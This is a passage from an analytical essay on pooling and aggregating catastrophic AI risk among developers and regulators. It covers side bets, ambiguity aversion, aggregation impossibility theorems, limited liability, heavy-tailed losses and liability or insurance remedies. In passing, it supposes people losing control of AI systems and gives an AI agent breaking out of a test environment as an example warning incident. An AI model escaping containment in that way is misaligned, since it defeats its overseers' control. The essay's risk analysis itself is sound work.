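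They reject both views for questions such as whether a war will break out in the Middle East next year. Nobody can measure that probability as they could a coin's, but people still criticise one another's estimates, ask experts for advice and change their minds. Whether AI software has a catastrophic flaw is surely a question of the same kind. Member A would want to know whether its 1% estimate rested on a bad test, which is hard to explain if the estimate is only a preference.

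The members' right to make their own mistakes is a separate argument for allowing the bets. Banning them also has a drawback, because A, B and C would again disagree about the testing budget. A planner could still hold them to the 50%, 30% and 20% shares and maximise the weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights and no fixed payments, the planner would put the probability of catastrophe at 6%, the share-weighted average from before, and would spend up to $1.96 billion on testing. That limit would differ from every member's own limit, and different weights would change it.

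So a modeller has to know whether the pool's contract lets members bet. The 3.05% figure predicts the choices of a pool that allows and honours bets. It does not estimate how dangerous the software is, and a regulator setting a safety budget has no reason to prefer it to the members' evidence.

### Members who hold a range of probabilities

A developer may be unable to settle on one probability. It might put the chance of the flaw only between 1% and 20%, and judge each option by whichever figure in that range makes it look worst. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*. It violates Savage's axioms, so a pool of such members is not, in general, an expected-utility maximiser.

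Suppose A, B and C all accept the range from 1% to 20%. For any project that leaves the pool poorer if the flaw exists, all three use 20%. They then have nothing to bet about, so A bears 50% of the loss, B 30% and C 20%, and the pool will pay up to $5.9 billion for a programme that is sure to find the flaw. If each had instead held one of the three figures and bet on it, the limit would have been $1.02 billion. The same spread of opinion therefore gives a limit nearly six times as high when every member accepts the whole range as when the members disagree with each other.

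For decisions of this kind, an analyst can treat the ambiguity-averse pool as one expected-utility maximiser with a belief of 20%. This stops working when an option pays more if the flaw exists. Suppose the pool has removed the loss, so its total is the same whether or not the flaw exists, and someone offers to buy or sell it a small contract for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the flaw exists. The pool will refuse to buy because it evaluates the purchase using a 1% probability of the flaw, and refuse to sell because it evaluates the sale using 20%. An expected-utility maximiser with any belief other than exactly 10% would either buy or sell.

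Some results about sharing carry over. For example, an equal split is still efficient among identical members who all consider the same set of probability models, as it is among identical expected-utility maximisers (Knispel, Laeven and Svindland, 2018, *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools*).

They also consider a growing pool in which each new member brings an independent risk of the same kind. With ordinary expected utility, the amount each member would pay above its average loss shrinks towards zero. With ambiguity, whether this extra amount disappears depends on how members treat doubtful models. It disappears in one version, but in another, where members add a penalty to less plausible models, some of it remains however large the pool becomes. A flaw in software that all the developers use is not an independent risk, so a larger pool of developers would get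 less benefit than either version suggests.

Ambiguity also reduces the scope for betting. In *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, Echenique and Pourbabaee (2026) consider two members who each hold a set of probabilities and whose combined wealth is the same in every state. They show that if some trade would benefit both members by a minimum margin, at least one of the sets must be very small when there are many possible states. Two members who each consider a wide range of probabilities plausible will therefore rarely find a bet worth making. The result does not directly cover a catastrophe, which changes the pool's total wealth.

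Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for members who do not reason from a single probability. The test looks for a single probability that would justify the trade, but these members may have a legitimate reason to trade that no single probability can express.

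## Harms that cannot be transferred between members

The results so far all assume that the members can divide a loss as they like, but some of the worst outcomes of AI would not allow this. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill A, B and C alike, and no contract could assign half of that loss to A and a fifth to C. If many people died but the economy survived, the members could still divide the financial cost, but not the deaths. If people lost control of AI systems, they might survive and still own things, but perhaps no court could enforce payments between them.

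### When nobody can pay afterwards

With side bets, A, B and C agreed that the pool should pay at most $1.02 billion for testing, although they put the chance of the flaw at 1%, 5% and 20%. Suppose instead that if nobody finds the flaw, it leaves no one able to pay or collect. To keep the numbers comparable, also suppose that each developer considers this outcome exactly as bad as paying its share of a $20 billion loss.

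A can no longer promise C money after the disaster, so A has no debt that would make it care more about the flaw. If the three split the cost of testing 50%, 30% and 20%, they disagree about the budget as they did without bets, with limits ranging from $340 million for A to $5.9 billion for C. A could still promise to pay if the tests found the flaw in time, but that promise would give A a reason to oppose testing.

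Payments made beforehand still work. If the programme costs $1.5 billion, C could pay $1.1 billion, B $300 million and A $100 million, and all three would be better off than without it. But they would have to negotiate a new split for every project, because no fixed sharing rule makes them all rank projects in the same order.

Proposals for existential AI risk also rely on payments that people can make while they are still alive. Trout proposes an indemnity that charges developers before each training run. He also discusses Gabriel Weil's idea that courts should add punitive damages for survivable accidents that are correlated with unsurvivable ones, but objects that such accidents may be hard to identify and that courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently.

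In the mixed case, the pool uses two different probabilities for the same flaw. Suppose the flaw would kill many people as well as costing $20 billion, and each developer's utility is the sum of a term for money and a term for the deaths. The developers can still bet, so the pool treats the financial loss as if the chance of the flaw were 3.05%. But the weighted sum of their expected utilities counts the deaths at each member's own probability. If the deaths carry the same weight for all three, that part of the sum uses the plain average of their estimates, 8.7%. An expected-utility maximiser would have to use the same probability for both losses.

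### Harsanyi's theorem

A group can have a single utility function even if its members can't divide anything. The economist John Harsanyi proved this in 1955 for members who agree on the probabilities. He assumed that each member is an expected-utility maximiser, that the group is one too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

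u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + b.

If the group also never goes against a preference that all its members share, none of the weights aᵢ needs to be negative.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that the group's utility for an option depends only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two options has an expected utility halfway between theirs, for each member and for the group. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average, and only a linear function of the members' utilities preserves these averages.

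An outcome in this theorem is a complete description of what happens to everyone, including who dies, so nothing has to be transferable. But the weights now matter much more than they did for A, B and C. Suppose two regulators agree that releasing an AI system carries a 3% chance of disaster. One thinks a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and the other thinks 20 times. With equal weights, the group counts a disaster as 60 delays, so the expected harm from release is 1.8 delays and the group waits. If the less worried regulator has 90% of the weight, a disaster counts as 28 delays, so the expected harm falls to 0.84 delays and the group releases it. In an equal-cautiousness pool with a shared belief, the same change of weights would only have moved money between the members.

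### Two regulators with opposite beliefs

Suppose two regulators, G and H, must jointly approve or reject a system that will damage one of their countries and benefit the other. In state 1 the damage falls on H's country, and in state 2 it falls on G's. The undamaged country gains 1, the damaged country loses 1, and approval also reduces each payoff by 0.1. G is 90% sure of state 1, and H is 90% sure of state 2.

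| | Result for G | Result for H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| State 2 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −0.2 |

G expects 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = +0.7, and H expects the same, so both want to approve the system. But a decision-maker whose utility is the equally weighted sum of G's and H's utilities loses 0.2 in either state, so it would reject the system whatever probabilities it assigned to the states.

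The group could instead add the two regulators' expected utilities, each calculated with that regulator's own belief. The total is +1.4, so the group approves. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that an agreement between two parties who share control of an AI system is efficient only if it maximises a weighted sum of this kind. But the sum does not correspond to a single belief and a single utility function. It uses a 90% probability of state 1 for the effects on G and a 10% probability for the effects on H.

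If the stakes were money, G and H would do better to reject the system and bet 1 on which state is the true one. Each would then expect to gain 0.8 instead of 0.7, because neither would pay the cost of approval. If the harm consists of deaths, however, approving the system may be the only way to place this bet.

Members can sometimes bet with decisions instead of money. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. They both prefer a rule that gives the whole cake to whoever guesses right to an even split, because each expects 27 from it. Two regulators could agree that whoever turns out to be right will have more say over later releases. A bet like this would be worthless if the event they bet on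 were extinction.

### Why no single belief can work

Giving G and H unequal weights does not solve the problem. Suppose the group gives G 60% of the weight and adopts G's belief. It now approves the system, but it would reject another system that both regulators would want. In that system, G would gain 0.1 in either state, while H would lose 1 in state 1 and gain 0.2 in state 2. H would expect to gain 0.08.

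Two theorems show that this kind of failure is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, consider procedures that derive the group's belief only from the members' beliefs and its utility only from their utilities. They prove that if the group must also adopt any belief that all members share, and choose efficiently, its belief must always be that of one particular member, a dictator.

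In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) finds that, under some technical conditions, a group that satisfies Savage's axioms and follows its members' unanimous preferences must have a dictator. The result does not assume that the group combines beliefs and utilities separately, and it needs only one given set of members, not a procedure for every possible set. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* restates the results in a simpler setting, and its two-member version is the easiest to apply. If two members have different beliefs, and neither one's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's, the group must copy both the belief and the utility function of one of them.

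The proof needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the group has the belief p₀ and the utility function u₀. As in Harsanyi's theorem, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, but each member now uses its own belief pᵢ. Measure every utility from the same starting outcome, so that the constants disappear. Options that differ only in what happens in state s give

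p₀(s)u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ(s)uᵢ.

Options that lead to the same outcome in every state give u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ. Substituting this into the previous equation and rearranging gives

Σᵢ aᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)]uᵢ = 0.

If no member's utility function is a combination of the others', the sum can be zero for every outcome only if each coefficient is zero. Every member therefore either has zero weight or holds the group's belief, so two members who disagree about the probabilities cannot both have nonzero weight.

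Even a dictator is ruled out if the group must also prefer an option whenever one member prefers it and nobody objects. A dictator who was indifferent between two options would break this rule by ignoring another member's preference, so no solution exists.

A, B and C differed in both beliefs and risk tolerance and still acted as one decision-maker. This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because Wilson's test applies only to how a pool ranks totals, and the members can divide each total as they like and bet on the state. Mongin's theorem applies to how the group ranks complete outcomes, including what happens to each member. When a harm can't be divided or paid for, A, B and C lose the freedom to divide and bet that let them pass Wilson's test.

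Larger groups can still act as one maximiser if their members' values happen to match. Suppose one regulator cares only about lives, another cares only about economic growth, and both put the chance of a flaw at 2%. A third regulator values lives as the first does and growth as the second does, and puts the chance at 10%. With equal weights, the three act as one maximiser that puts the chance at 6%. If the regulator who cares only about lives gets double weight, the group's probability is about 4.7% for effects on lives but still 6% for effects on growth, so the three no longer act as one maximiser.

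Mongin also lets the value of an outcome depend on the state, as the value of money to a person may depend on whether they are alive. If utilities can vary freely between states, the conflict disappears, but the group no longer has a definite belief, because an analyst could double the probability of a state relative to the others and halve the utilities in it without changing any choice. With enough further assumptions to determine the belief, similar impossibility results return, though only for some sets of states and under stronger technical conditions.

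Members who are unsure of their own probabilities face much the same problem. Suppose each regulator holds a range of probabilities and ranks one option above another only if it does better at every probability in the range. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) extends a theorem that requires the group's range to lie inside the range of every member with any weight. Ranges of 1% to 5% and 3% to 10% overlap between 3% and 5%, so the group can give both regulators weight. Nakamura shows that if members also find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, the group must ignore at least one member unless they all share a most plausible probability. If one regulator thinks 2% is most plausible and the other 6%, the group must ignore one of them even though their ranges overlap.

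### Unanimous for incompatible reasons

G and H agree on approval only because each expects the other's country to suffer. Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both want to fight, but at least one would not if they had similar beliefs.

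Gilboa and colleagues argue that society has no reason to endorse the duel just because both men want it, though they don't claim that it should be stopped. Their *restricted Pareto condition* therefore applies Harsanyi's indifference condition only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that all the members agree on, such as a bet on a fair coin. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and the group's belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs. The group can then be modelled as a single maximiser again without making any member a dictator.

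Part of the proof shows how the condition constrains the group's beliefs. Suppose every member gives some event a probability of 50%, but the group gives it 60%. The members are indifferent between receiving a prize if the event happens and receiving it if it doesn't, but the group is not, which violates the condition. So the group must give a probability of 50% to any event that every member gives 50%. Gilboa and colleagues also assume that the members can divide the possible states as finely as they like, and show that the group's probability for every event must then be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The weights could still be zero or negative unless the group meets further conditions.

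With equal weights, G and H now form a group that puts state 1 at 50% and rejects the system. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) find it puzzling that weakening the Pareto condition in this way allows a society to contradict its members' unanimous wishes. This contradiction is a serious problem for prediction, because if G and H can act whenever both consent, they will approve the system, but a model that uses the average belief will wrongly predict that they reject it. The contradiction is less of a problem for someone advising them, since G and H cannot both be right about where the damage will fall.

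Another criticism is that members may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the other knows. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*, and Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that the restricted condition does not guard against it. Suppose a fault in an AI system has three possible causes. G has ruled out cause 1, H has ruled out cause 2, and each thinks the two remaining causes equally likely. Both therefore put cause 3 at 50%, and so does an average of their beliefs. Both would reject a repair that costs 0.6 and brings a benefit of 1 only if cause 3 is to blame. But if they shared what they knew, they would know that cause 3 was to blame and that the repair was worth making.

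A geometric mean would give cause 3 a probability of 100%, as *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out for a similar example about a horse race. It also handles new evidence better, because the result is the same whether people average their probabilities before or after updating. Suppose two regulators put the chance of a flaw at 1% and 20%, and a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the flaw exists. With an arithmetic mean, they get 54% if they average first and 40% if they update first.

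More broadly, Pivato and Tchouante see no reason for one theorem to settle both how much each person's interests should count, which is an ethical question, and how likely a disaster is, which depends on the evidence. Their own conditions deal with the two separately. To combine utilities, they use events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as whether a distant decimal digit of some physical measurement is odd. This gives a weighted sum of utilities and leaves the group's belief open. To combine beliefs, they use choices between options with only two possible outcomes, where all the members agree which outcome is better. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also uses options on which the members' tastes agree, but for groups that hold a set of probabilities.

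All these approaches require someone to know the members' beliefs and values separately. Savage's axioms don't guarantee this, because they only guarantee that some belief and some utility function reproduce a person's choices. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* adds that these must be the person's actual reasons. When a regulator votes to delay a release, an analyst must find out whether it thinks a disaster is likely or thinks even a small chance is too much.

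### A common release threshold

Suppose three regulators must set one limit on how dangerous a system may be before they block its release. They can be modelled as one expected-utility maximiser if they share the same values, even when they disagree about the danger. For example, if they all think a disaster would be ten times as bad as a delay, they should release a system only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If they estimate that chance at 1%, 5% and 20%, adding their expected utilities with equal weights ranks the options as one decision-maker would using the average, 8.7%, so the group releases the system.

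Because the regulators are not betting with each other, their risk tolerances do not affect this average, but their weights do. If the most worried regulator's weight doubles, the average rises to 11.5% and the group blocks the release. That regulator could also get the release blocked by exaggerating, since claiming that the chance was 30% would raise the average to 12%.

The model fails when the regulators also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. This can happen even with extinction, which is bad for everyone. Suppose a successful release is worth +1 to each of two regulators. The first puts the chance of extinction at 1% and values extinction at −50, so its expected value for release is 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49. The second puts the chance at 30% but values extinction at −1, so its expected value is 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40. Both vote for release. A decision-maker with their average belief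 (15.5%) and average value for extinction (−25.5) would get an expected value of about −3.1 and block it.

The vote combines the less worried regulator's probability with the less caring regulator's values, a combination that neither of them holds. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the regulators thought the system was safe, although one of them puts the chance of extinction at 30%.

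The usual argument for respecting a unanimous choice is that people are the best judges of what they want. Mongin accepts this for values but not for factual judgements, which others can check against logic and evidence. He admits that the line between the two is blurred, since someone who thinks a hole in the ozone layer is bad relies on scientific facts about its effects. He still prefers to combine people's values and probabilities separately, provided that someone can find out what they are.

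His argument is even stronger for regulators, because most of the people who would die have not agreed to the risk. Unlike two duellists, who are at least risking their own lives, G and H are risking the lives of other people, who may not share their beliefs or values.

A regulatory body could therefore ask its members to share their evidence before voting, and to state separately how likely they think each disaster is and how bad it would be. Sharing evidence would deal with complementary ignorance, and the separate answers would reveal spurious unanimity. Members could still misreport their views to influence the result, as the most worried regulator could in the threshold example, but votes alone would not show whether members agreed about the danger or had reached the same decision for incompatible reasons.

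## Losses larger than the pool's assets

Even a purely financial harm can fall outside the members' agreement, because they may not own enough to pay for it. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they have put into it. If a pool causes a loss larger than its assets, it pays out everything it has, and the victims or the state bear the rest. Lawyers call a party that can't pay its full damages *judgment-proof*.

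Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash would barely cover the Katrina damage, but no developer could pay for the pandemic.

### What a pool with limited assets maximises

Suppose a risk-neutral pool with $100 billion in assets must choose between two ways of releasing a system. The first has a 10% chance of a $120 billion loss, and the second has a 6% chance of a $1,000 billion loss.

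| Option | Pool's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone else | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing $120 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 6% chance of losing $1,000 billion | $6 billion | $54 billion | $60 billion |

The pool picks the second option, which does five times as much expected harm. It still acts as one expected-utility maximiser, and the model predicts its choice correctly if the analyst defines its loss as the smaller of the harm and the pool's assets. But the analyst cannot infer from this choice which option is better for anyone outside the pool.

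Risk aversion doesn't help, because either disaster leaves the pool with nothing. Any pool that prefers more money to less will choose the smaller chance of ruin, provided that its utility at zero is finite. (With logarithmic utility, both options are infinitely bad and the pool cannot rank them.)

The same distortion affects spending on safety. The pool would pay at most $6 billion for a test that removed the second risk, although the test would be worth $60 billion to everyone together. It would pay nothing for an emergency plan that prevented $52.8 billion of expected harm by cutting the second loss from $1,000 billion to $120 billion.

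### When one member runs out of money

The exponential model of A, B and C assumed that each could pay any sum the sharing rule required. Suppose A has only $15 billion. If the three agree on the probabilities and have equal weights, A pays half of any loss. It can pay its $10 billion share of a $20 billion loss, but it cannot pay its full share of a loss above $30 billion.

With the side bets, however, A owed $20.8 billion after a $20 billion loss when the developers put the chance of the flaw at 1%, 5% and 20%. That is $5.8 billion more than A now has. It could pay both its bet and its share of the loss only if the loss were below about $8.4 billion.

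The effect on the testing budget depends on who covers A's shortfall. If B and C must cover it, then under the efficient division B pays $6.3 billion instead of $2.8 billion, and C receives $1.3 billion instead of $3.7 billion. The most the pool should spend on testing, judged by the weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, then rises from $1.02 billion to $1.30 billion. If B and C keep to their original amounts and outside victims bear the shortfall, the limit falls to about $670 million.

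A's limited assets also change the pool's attitude to risk. Once A has nothing left, B and C bear every further dollar of loss, and the pool's risk tolerance drops from $20 billion to $10 billion. If the members share a belief, the drop happens at the same total loss in every state, so the pool still has a single utility function. That function is no longer exponential, and it depends on the weights, because a side payment to A raises the total loss at which A runs out of assets.

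If the members disagree and bet, the pool fails Wilson's test. A runs out of assets at a loss of $8.4 billion if the flaw exists, but not until about $31 billion if it doesn't and the loss has another cause. For losses between those two figures, the pool's risk tolerance is $10 billion if the flaw exists and $20 billion if it doesn't.

### One flaw in everyone's software

Insurance usually works by combining risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. If many companies build on the same AI model, one flaw in it could harm them all at once.

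The exponential formula that Knispel and colleagues use for growing pools shows how much this matters. Suppose ten developers each have a risk tolerance of $10 billion and a 5% chance of losing $10 billion.

| Situation | Each developer's expected loss | What each would pay above that to be rid of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each bears its own loss | $500 million | $324 million |
| They share ten independent losses equally | $500 million | $24 million |
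| They share ten losses that one flaw causes together | $500 million | $324 million |
| They share a single $10 billion loss | $50 million | $2.4 million |

Sharing the ten simultaneous losses achieves nothing, because each developer passes nine tenths of its loss to the others and takes on the same amount of theirs. Sharing a single loss still helps a lot, even though there is nothing to diversify, because each developer bears only a tenth of it. So a newcomer helps the pool if it brings money without another copy of the loss, as an investor that doesn't depend on the flawed model would. Another company that had built its products on the model would not help, because it would add its own loss.

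Most real cases would fall in between. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.3, sharing among ten members leaves each with 37% of the variance it would face alone, and even an enormous pool can't reduce that below 30%.

### Pools that are too small to help

Independent losses can also make a pool dangerous if they are large compared with its members' assets. Suppose each developer has $10 billion and an independent 5% chance of causing a $30 billion loss, and the members split every loss equally.

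| Developers in the pool | Chance that each loses everything | Expected cost to each | Expected harm left to outsiders, per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 2 | 9.8% | $975 million | $525 million |
| 3 | 14.3% | $1.43 billion | $74 million |
| 4 | 1.4% | $1.43 billion | $74 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | $1.50 billion | $2 million |

In a pool of two or three, one catastrophe ruins every member. A pool of four can survive one catastrophe but not two. A developer that mainly wanted to survive would join three others but would refuse to form a pool with just one or two, so the pool might never start.

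*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) describes a similar problem among insurers. Insurers may decline to offer catastrophe cover or to take part in reinsurance, even though the reinsurance market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. In the paper's model, this happens when insurers have limited liability and the risks have heavy tails, meaning that extreme losses are not especially rare. The paper suggests that a central agency could coordinate the insurers.

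The table also shows why owners who care only about expected profit would refuse to join a pool of any size. Pooling makes them pay for harm that outsiders would otherwise have borne. This makes their objective account for more of the total harm and lowers their expected profit.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, find that risk sharing that suits each financial institution can be bad for society, which does best with less sharing and a lower chance of a massive collapse. In the table, the probability that both developers fail is 0.25% if they stay separate and 9.8% if they pool. Joint failure would matter more if the developers were needed after the disaster. Friedman worries that bankrupting a firm could remove the one best placed to prevent further harm.

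### Losses without a finite average

A loss has a Pareto distribution if the chance that it exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the *tail index*. A lower index makes extreme losses more likely. With an index of 1 and a smallest loss of $1 billion, the chance of losing more than $10 billion is 10%, and the chance of losing more than $100 billion is 1%. Each tenfold range of losses ($1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on) adds about $2.3 billion to the average loss, so the average is infinite, as it is for any index of 1 or less.

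If the average loss is infinite, a risk-averse member's expected utility is minus infinity, because its utility falls at least in proportion to a large loss. A 10% chance of such a loss then has the same expected utility as a 1% chance, so the pool can't use expected utility to choose between them. With exponential utility, this can happen even when the average loss is finite. Because e^(loss/T) grows faster than any power of the loss, A, B and C would have an expected utility of minus infinity for any uncapped Pareto loss.

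Diversification can also do harm. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that a weighted average of several such losses is more likely than any one of them to exceed any given amount above the smallest possible loss. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The losses all have the same distribution.
- That distribution is "super-Pareto", meaning that an increasing, convex function of a Pareto loss with an index of 1 can generate it. Every Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less qualifies.
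- The losses are independent or *weakly negatively associated*, so that learning that one loss is small never makes it more likely that the others are small.

If the average loss is finite, the result fails under any kind of dependence, except in the trivial case where the losses are always identical.

Suppose two developers each face an independent Pareto loss of at least $1 billion and agree to split both losses equally. Splitting the losses changes each developer's chance of losing more than $15 billion as follows.

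| Tail index | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 0.26% |

Sharing reduces how much of its own loss each developer bears but exposes it to the other's. When the index is 1, the second effect outweighs the first. Each loss is at least $1 billion, so the two average at least $15 billion whenever either one reaches $29 billion. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (28/29)², or 6.78%, which is already more than the 6.67% chance that a single loss exceeds $15 billion.

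The theorem compares bearing half of each of two losses with bearing all of one. It is not an argument against A, B and C dividing a single loss, because a share of a loss is always smaller than the whole.

Later work generalises the result. According to *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024), spreading exposure more evenly over more losses leads to even worse outcomes when the index is 1 or less. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension to independent Pareto losses with different distributions. The result is harder to extend to positively correlated losses, which a shared AI model would create. In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) show that it still holds if the losses are sometimes independent and sometimes all identical, but they found no other natural kind of positive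 dependence for which it holds.

They also study a market in which each member starts with one such loss and can trade it. In any equilibrium, members at most swap whole losses and never share them. But an outsider with no such loss and a greater tolerance for risk may be able to take on some of the loss, to everyone's benefit. A government or an investor could therefore help developers with these losses even though the developers could not help one another.

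### What caps do to these results

No real loss can exceed everything people own, so an infinite average loss is only an approximation. Whether capping losses restores the benefit of diversification depends on where the cap applies.

Limited liability caps the total a member can pay, but sharing can still make a member more likely to lose everything. With an index of 1, a developer with $15 billion has a 6.7% chance of losing everything if it bears its risk alone and a 7.4% chance if it shares, the same as in the table.

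A cap on each separate loss makes the average loss finite, and a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with unlimited liability would then prefer to diversify. But Chen and colleagues show that sharing still raises each member's chance of losing more than a moderate amount. If two developers split losses capped at $1,000 billion each, this holds for every amount up to $500 billion.

*The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion for another family of capped losses, if the range of possible losses is wide enough for the number of risks. It also shows that an expected-utility maximiser may again prefer not to diversify if its utility function becomes convex for large losses. Limited liability has this effect because further losses cost the owners nothing once the assets are gone. In the paper's model, adding risks can do harm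 until there are enough of them, after which adding more starts to help. A handful of developers facing losses that might run into trillions could easily have too few risks to reach that point.

Limited liability makes the pool's expected cost finite, but only by leaving out most of the harm. For example, if losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 billion and an index of 0.65, and total damage can't exceed $100 trillion, the average loss is about $159 billion. A pool with $100 billion in assets would pay an average of only $12.5 billion, or 8% of that loss.

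### Whether AI losses belong in this class

Nobody can yet estimate a tail index for AI losses, because AI has not caused enough large ones. Chen and colleagues give no AI examples, but they collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, and 1 or less for the worst cost overruns in information technology projects.

The cyber figure is the closest comparison, since a crippling cyberattack is one of the AI disasters that industry insiders expect. But it is weak evidence, because past cyber losses came from human attackers and older software, and some standard ways of estimating an index are unreliable when samples are small or losses are connected. Chen and colleagues also say that nobody can be sure any real data set came from an infinite-mean model.

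An analyst can still use these distributions to test how much the tail matters, by raising the largest possible loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion. If the pool's preferred safety budget barely changes, the tail doesn't matter much. If the budget changes a lot, it depends mainly on the cap the analyst chose. For a pool with limited liability, the analyst should run this test on the total harm, because losses beyond the pool's assets don't affect the budget it prefers.

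### Which remedies bring the pool closer to total harm

With a free government backstop, taxpayers would compensate the victims. The pool with $100 billion would still choose the more harmful option, because its expected costs would still be $10 billion and $6 billion.

A backstop with the right price would change the choice. Suppose the government charges in advance for the harm it expects to cover. The fee would be about $2.2 billion for the first option and $57.4 billion for the second, which brings the pool's total expected costs to $12 billion and $60 billion. (The fees slightly exceed the $2 billion and $54 billion in the first table because paying them leaves the pool with less money for victims.)

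This works only if the fee varies with the pool's choice. Trout criticises the American nuclear scheme because it calculated an operator's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed factor, so operators could not lower their fees by taking more care. His own scheme would charge for computing power, so it would influence the size of a training run. It would reward a careful run over a careless one of the same size only if the experts' risk estimates differed between the two.

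Under Friedman's residual liability, other firms pay any damages beyond the pool's assets, so the pool's own costs are still $10 billion and $6 billion. But if all the firms together own more than $200 billion, the second option costs them more than the first, so the industry as a whole would prefer the first. The remedy therefore depends on whether the other firms can see what the pool is doing and stop it. It also does little about a flaw that all the firms share. If four developers with $10 billion each were to cause $30 billion of damage apiece at the same moment, they would pay $40 billion of the $120 billion total with or without the scheme.

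Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody can prove that it was careless. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) proposes this rule for the largest AI models when they kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, badly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. If victims could otherwise prove fault only half the time, the rule would double the pool's expected costs, from $5 billion to $10 billion and from $3 billion to $6 billion. These figures are closer to the total harm, but the pool would still make the same choice. The proposal would also let victims recover the full sum from any developer in the chain that produced the model, which helps only if several developers were involved. The institute's summary lists no requirement to carry insurance.

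Compulsory insurance can go further, because the pool pays a premium beforehand for damage it could never pay for afterwards. Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would combine it with a cap on liability set well above what developers could pay. He thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. With fair premiums and a cap of $200 billion, both of the pool's options would cost it $12 billion, so it would be indifferent between them even though one does five times as much harm as the other. In that case, doing less may be what is needed. Trout answers that without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive, and that AI may benefit the public in ways that a developer's accounts leave out.

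Insurance also helps when members misjudge the danger, because a premium makes them pay according to the insurer's estimate instead of their own. Trout suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the risks. But the insurer has to be able to tell a safe release from a dangerous one and have the money to pay claims. Buying $50 million of extra cover, about the most that specialist AI policies offer, would add only $3 million to the second option's expected cost of $6 billion.

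## Whether the agreement survives new evidence, hidden actions and exit

Every agreement described so far fixes in advance who pays what, on the assumption that the members will keep to it. But a real pool would last for years, and over that time its members would learn new information, overtake one another, skip precautions that nobody else can see and withhold some of their opinions.

### New evidence

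Suppose two members start with equal weights. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of a warning incident next year, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, and the second thinks there is a 50% chance. If the incident happens, an efficient agreement must from then on give the second member five times as much weight as the first.

Critch proved the general result for two parties who share a machine that acts for them repeatedly, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, developed it. After a series of observations h, an efficient machine chooses the action that maximises

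w₁ P₁(h) E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂ P₂(h) E₂[U₂ | h].

Here w₁ is the first member's starting weight, P₁(h) is the probability this member gave to the observations h beforehand, and E₁[U₁ | h] is the member's expected utility after seeing them. Each member's beliefs still determine how good an action looks for that member, but they now also determine how much weight the member gets.

This follows from how the members value the plan at the start. Each member's expected utility is a sum over everything the machine might observe, with each term multiplied by the probability that member assigns to the observation. The machine can choose a separate action for each observation. After the incident, the first member's term is multiplied by 0.1 and the second's by 0.5, which gives weights of 1 to 5. Without the incident, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, so the weights are 9 to 5. If the members had assigned the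 incident the same probability, the factors would cancel and the weights would not change.

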